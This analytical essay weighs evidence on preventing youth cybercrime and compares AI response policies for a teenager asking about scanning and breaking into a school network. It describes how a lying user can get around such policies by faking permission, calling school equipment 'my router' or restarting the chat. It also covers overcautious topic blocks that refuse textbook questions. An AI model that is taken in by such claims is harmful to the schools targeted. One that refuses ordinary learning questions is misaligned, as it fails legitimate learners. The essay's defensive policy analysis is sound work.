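Since at least 2014, British police have visited young people suspected of minor computer crimes, sent them warning letters, and invited some to day-long workshops with a parent, where security companies talk about careers. *An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention* (Bada, Hutchings and colleagues, 2023) surveyed people who had received these interventions. Their most common reasons for getting involved were fun (13 people), an interesting challenge (12) and improving their skills (10), while only two wanted money.

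Self-reported offending fell significantly afterward. Of the 20 people who answered the question, 14 reported no offenses since, and nobody reported more than before. But the police had invited 182 people and only 23 took part, and those still breaking the law had good reason to decline. Six people gave explanations that had little to do with the police, such as having grown up or stopped playing the game. People who attended a workshop reported no less offending afterward than those who got only a visit or a letter.

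The survey also suggests that ignorance of the law explains some offenses better than others. Fourteen of the 23 respondents said they had believed beforehand that knocking a service offline was always illegal, and 19 said the same about getting into a protected computer. The police had explained the law to many of them before the survey, so their memories of what they believed may be biased. Still, a teenager about to try a password on someone else's system probably suspects that it isn't allowed.

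The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) covers many more people: 1,041 who were referred to the program between December 2017 and April 2025. Police records show that six of them (0.58%) had a proven computer-misuse offense after referral, and 144 (13.8%) had a proven offense of any kind. The NCA compares the second figure with national reoffending rates of 32.9% for juveniles and 25.8% for adults.

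These numbers are encouraging, but the comparisons are weak. The national rates cover people already convicted or cautioned, while the program also takes people who have only shown signs of getting involved, and 262 of its participants were under 14. For computer crime, the NCA used a benchmark of 1.14%, the share of British teenagers in a general survey who admitted to persistent cyber offending. Few such offenses reach a police record, so proven offenses should be rarer than admitted ones whether or not the program works. The benchmark also falls within the NCA's margin of error, 0.3% to 1.3%. The agency says that it had no comparison group and makes no causal claims.

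### Advertisements and warning banners

Some police messages reach people before they commit an offence. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google advertisements warning people in Britain who searched for booter services, which sell denial-of-service attacks, that such attacks are illegal. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) measured attacks using decoy computers that booters tried to use. Attacks on British targets had been rising through 2017, with a trend-line slope of 3.2. During the campaign the slope was −0.1, so growth had stopped. In the United States, where the advertisements were not shown, the slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8.

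Collier and colleagues thought the campaign had probably discouraged new customers, but warned that something else could have caused the change. Attacks on British victims began to rise again a few months after the advertisements ended. The study also classified attacks by the country of the victim, assuming that many attackers live in the same country as their victims. By comparison, news of court cases had no consistent effect, while an FBI operation that closed several booters in December 2018 cut attacks by about a third for ten weeks.

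Later campaigns were less impressive. In *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023) used about two million recorded attacks to compare six European countries that ran such advertisements in 2021 and 2022 with six that didn't. They found mixed results and concluded that the campaigns were "not clearly effective" in the short term. In an earlier Dutch trial, messages about spoiling the game for friends got more clicks than legal warnings. That may be a useful hint about tone, though clicks don't show that anyone changed their mind.

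Warnings that appear after a break-in seem to do even less. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (2014), David Maimon and colleagues ran two experiments on computers set up for intruders to attack. The first had 86 computers and 1,058 intrusions, and the second had 502 computers and 3,768 intrusions. Once an intruder got in, some computers showed a banner saying that unauthorized use was prohibited and monitored and could lead to prosecution. The banner shortened visits, but it didn't make intruders leave at once or break in less often.

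CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programs, reviewed this work and two other trials and labeled warning banners "Ineffective". In one of those trials, banners on hacked computers had no significant effect on whether intruders typed any commands on their first visit or came back later. In the other, they had no significant effect on whether intruders looked around or changed file permissions.

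These intruders may have had little in common with a curious teenager. In one trial, the computers let intruders in only after 150 to 200 failed logins, which suggests that many of them were automated programs. Moneva and Leukfeldt note that critics have raised this objection. A warning about criminal penalties can't deter a program. The trials are therefore good evidence against relying on a warning to stop an attack in progress, but weak evidence about how a warning affects someone who is still deciding whether to attack.

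### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to assume good intentions unless the user gives a reason not to. A model can therefore discuss how shoplifters operate with someone who might own a shop, but should refuse someone who asks how to get away with shoplifting. It should also withhold detailed instructions for illegal or seriously harmful acts, but still be willing to explain the subject. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which models should put these users' safety ahead of other goals and encourage them to seek help from people they trust offline.

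Anthropic published its current style of rules, a long document called Claude's constitution, in January 2026. Under the constitution, Claude should weigh how likely and how severe a harm is, whether the information is freely available anyway, and whether the user wants general knowledge or step-by-step instructions. It should also avoid assuming bad intent on little evidence and lecturing people who didn't ask for advice. Context can be a reason to help or to refuse. For example, Claude should help someone reset the password to a bank account, but not if they say the account is their grandmother's and they plan to steal from it.

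The constitution also suggests that when Claude can't check a user's story, it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million means harm. Others are fine to answer even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little harm with the answer.

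In a simple version of this reasoning, *h* honest people and *m* malicious people send a message. Helping is worth *b* to each honest person and lets each malicious person do *d* of additional harm. Helping everyone is then worthwhile if

*hb* > *md*

Suppose 990 honest people and 10 malicious ones ask how port scans work. Helping is worthwhile unless the additional harm per malicious person is more than 99 times the benefit per honest one. Nmap's free guide already explains port scans, so the additional harm is close to zero and almost certainly below that threshold. For a working exploit against hospital equipment, the additional harm could be enormous, and the benefit to 990 honest people wouldn't be enough to justify an answer.

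But *m* depends on the policy. Suppose a model helps anyone break into a school system if they say the school has agreed, and 90 more attackers learn to say so. The number of honest people per attacker then falls from 99 to 9.9. A developer therefore has to imagine who will send a message once people know what help it gets them. When a claim takes no effort to make, the model should give only help that would be acceptable if the claim were false.

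### Six questions from a 16-year-old

Suppose a 16-year-old asks a public model six questions over an evening. They ask how port scans work, then how to scan their home network, then how to scan their school's. They find a login page on the school's network and ask what it is. Then they ask about trying the default password, and finally what to do after getting in.

A developer could handle this conversation in at least four ways. With a topic block, the AI refuses anything to do with scanning or break-ins. With a content-based rule, it assesses the technical content of each request, as Linder and colleagues propose, and ignores the user's story. With an identity check, it gives everyone general explanations but reserves practical help for verified adults. With a conduct-based rule, its answer depends on what the user plans to do and whose system is involved.

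| Question | Topic block | Content-based rule | Identity check | Conduct-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do port scans work? | Refuses | Explains | Explains | Explains |
| How do I scan my home network? | Refuses | Helps | Refuses | Helps, and mentions asking whoever runs it |
| How do I scan my school's? | Refuses | Helps, since the technique is the same | Refuses | Asks whether the school has agreed, and otherwise offers a practice machine |
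| What is this login page? | Refuses | Explains | Explains | Explains, advises going no further and suggests whom to tell |
| Should I try the default password? | Refuses | Could go either way | Refuses | Says no and why, and offers the same exercise on a practice system |
| I'm in. What now? | Refuses | Refuses most requests | Refuses | Says to log out, change nothing and tell a responsible adult |

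The topic block fails at the start because it refuses a question that any networking textbook answers. The student can easily find a video instead, without being asked whose network it is. The NCA found that young offenders often learned to use attack tools from videos.

The content-based rule does well on the first two questions and is hard to fool. But like Anthropic's categories, it can't distinguish home from school when the technique is identical. Trying a default password takes no expertise, so the model would add almost nothing, yet for this student it is the step from looking at the school's system to entering it. A rule that measures only technical help could easily treat the most important decision of the evening as trivial.

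The identity check denies the student practical help even with their own router, while a verified adult could get help with the school's network without the school's permission. It also refuses to answer the last question, although somebody who has just entered a school system and asks what to do next may be frightened, and good advice could still prevent most of the harm.

The conduct-based answer is the closest to how a good teacher would treat the student. The model asks about permission only when the student's reply would change what help it gives, so it explains how scans work without lecturing about the law. When the school comes up, the model can say that the network belongs to someone else, that the law on scanning varies by country, and that the student should ask whoever runs the school's computers. If the student has no permission, the model doesn't help with the scan but keeps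 teaching.

The best time for the model to suggest a report is when a student has reached the login page but has not tried the password. A student who tells a teacher "I can reach this page from the student Wi-Fi, and I don't think I should be able to" has given the school useful information and admitted fairly little. Once they have tried the password, a full report would also mean admitting that. The model should be honest about this and not promise that the school will be grateful. It can suggest talking to a parent or a trusted teacher first, particularly if the school has no published rules for reporting flaws.

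The model should answer the fifth question by explaining that an easily guessed password doesn't make a page public, and that logging in could be a crime even if the student changes nothing. At the sixth, it should help the student stop. It shouldn't give advice on looking around, copying files or hiding traces, even to undo what the student has done, because tampering with records would make it harder for the school to work out what happened.

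### The same story from a liar

Suppose an adult who wants the pupils' records sends the same six messages, claiming to be 16. With the topic block, this person gets no help from the system, although free guides cover the early questions. With the content-based rule, they get the scan, and they would have got it without lying. The identity check stops them unless they show a passport. If they do, the system may help them more than it would have helped the student.

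The conduct-based answer gives dishonest users an explanation of scanning, help with a home network and advice to log out. They can use the home network help at the school, since a model usually can't tell which network a user is on. This is a real weakness. Asking about permission informs honest users but barely slows down anyone willing to lie about having the school's agreement.

A lie about having permission does little damage if the claim unlocks only a light scan, which free software can already do. The claim shouldn't unlock help with getting past the login page. A student whose school really has invited them to test that page can have the person in charge supervise, or can practice the technique on a copy. Refusing will occasionally frustrate such a student, but that is much less harmful than what could happen to the school if the system helped a liar.

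The liar can still get some help by calling the school's equipment "my router" and asking where to find its default password. A model that helps owners will answer, because the password is usually printed in a public manual. No policy based on conversation can prevent this without also failing people locked out of their own devices. An agent that can connect to the login page should be stricter, since it would be logging in, not just repeating a manual.

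Less obviously, the policy also rewards lying. A student who truthfully says the network belongs to their school gets less help than one who claims to own it, and the honest student can start a new chat and change the story. Campbell and colleagues similarly found that models refused students more often when they mentioned their authorization. The best remedy is probably to reward honesty by giving someone who admits they have no permission an equally interesting place to try the same thing.

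### Practice systems and the evidence for using them

Many systems are open to learners for practice. They can try a first scan on Nmap's public test machine. For login pages and break-ins, they can run a deliberately flawed program on their own computer, such as Juice Shop, an imitation online store that volunteers at the security nonprofit OWASP maintain. In a "capture the flag" contest, players score points by breaking into vulnerable systems and finding short pieces of text that the organizers have hidden there. Carnegie Mellon University runs a free one, picoCTF, for middle and high school students. The flaws in these programs and contests are realistic, and the owners want people to exploit them.

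These systems offer much of what young offenders told the National Crime Agency (NCA) and Bada and colleagues they were looking for, including a challenge, better skills and other people's respect. That makes them sensible to recommend, but it doesn't show that they prevent crime. The NCA reported that after one British contest in December 2020, the vast majority of players who responded said they understood the Computer Misuse Act better. Among the workshop participants in Bada and colleagues' survey, two had gone on to capture-the-flag events, one had started an apprenticeship and one had found a full-time job. Neither group was compared with similar people who were never offered these activities, and practice could also make a determined offender more capable.

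The NCA's first advertising campaign gives a little more support for telling people about the law early, although the later European results weaken it. Warnings can also backfire. Bada and colleagues list several ways crime prevention programs might encourage offending, including the appeal of what is forbidden and the status of having worried the police. A model that reacts to an ordinary question with alarm could have the same effect, so a calm explanation seems safer.

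Only indirect evidence supports directing students to a teacher: the NCA found that schools were better than its own investigations at spotting skilled students. Asking about permission is only a proposal, based on the law and on the advice hackers give one another. None of these studies tested whether asking changes what people do next.

Bada and colleagues recommended a randomized trial of police workshops, and an AI company could run a similar trial of its chatbot's answers much more cheaply. When users ask about a school's network, the company could randomly give some a plain refusal and others an explanation with a practice machine, then compare how many in each group later ask for help getting into someone else's system. The company would need to handle minors' data carefully, and it couldn't see what users did elsewhere. Some students might also learn to claim that the system is their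 own, and the company would have to avoid counting them as successes.
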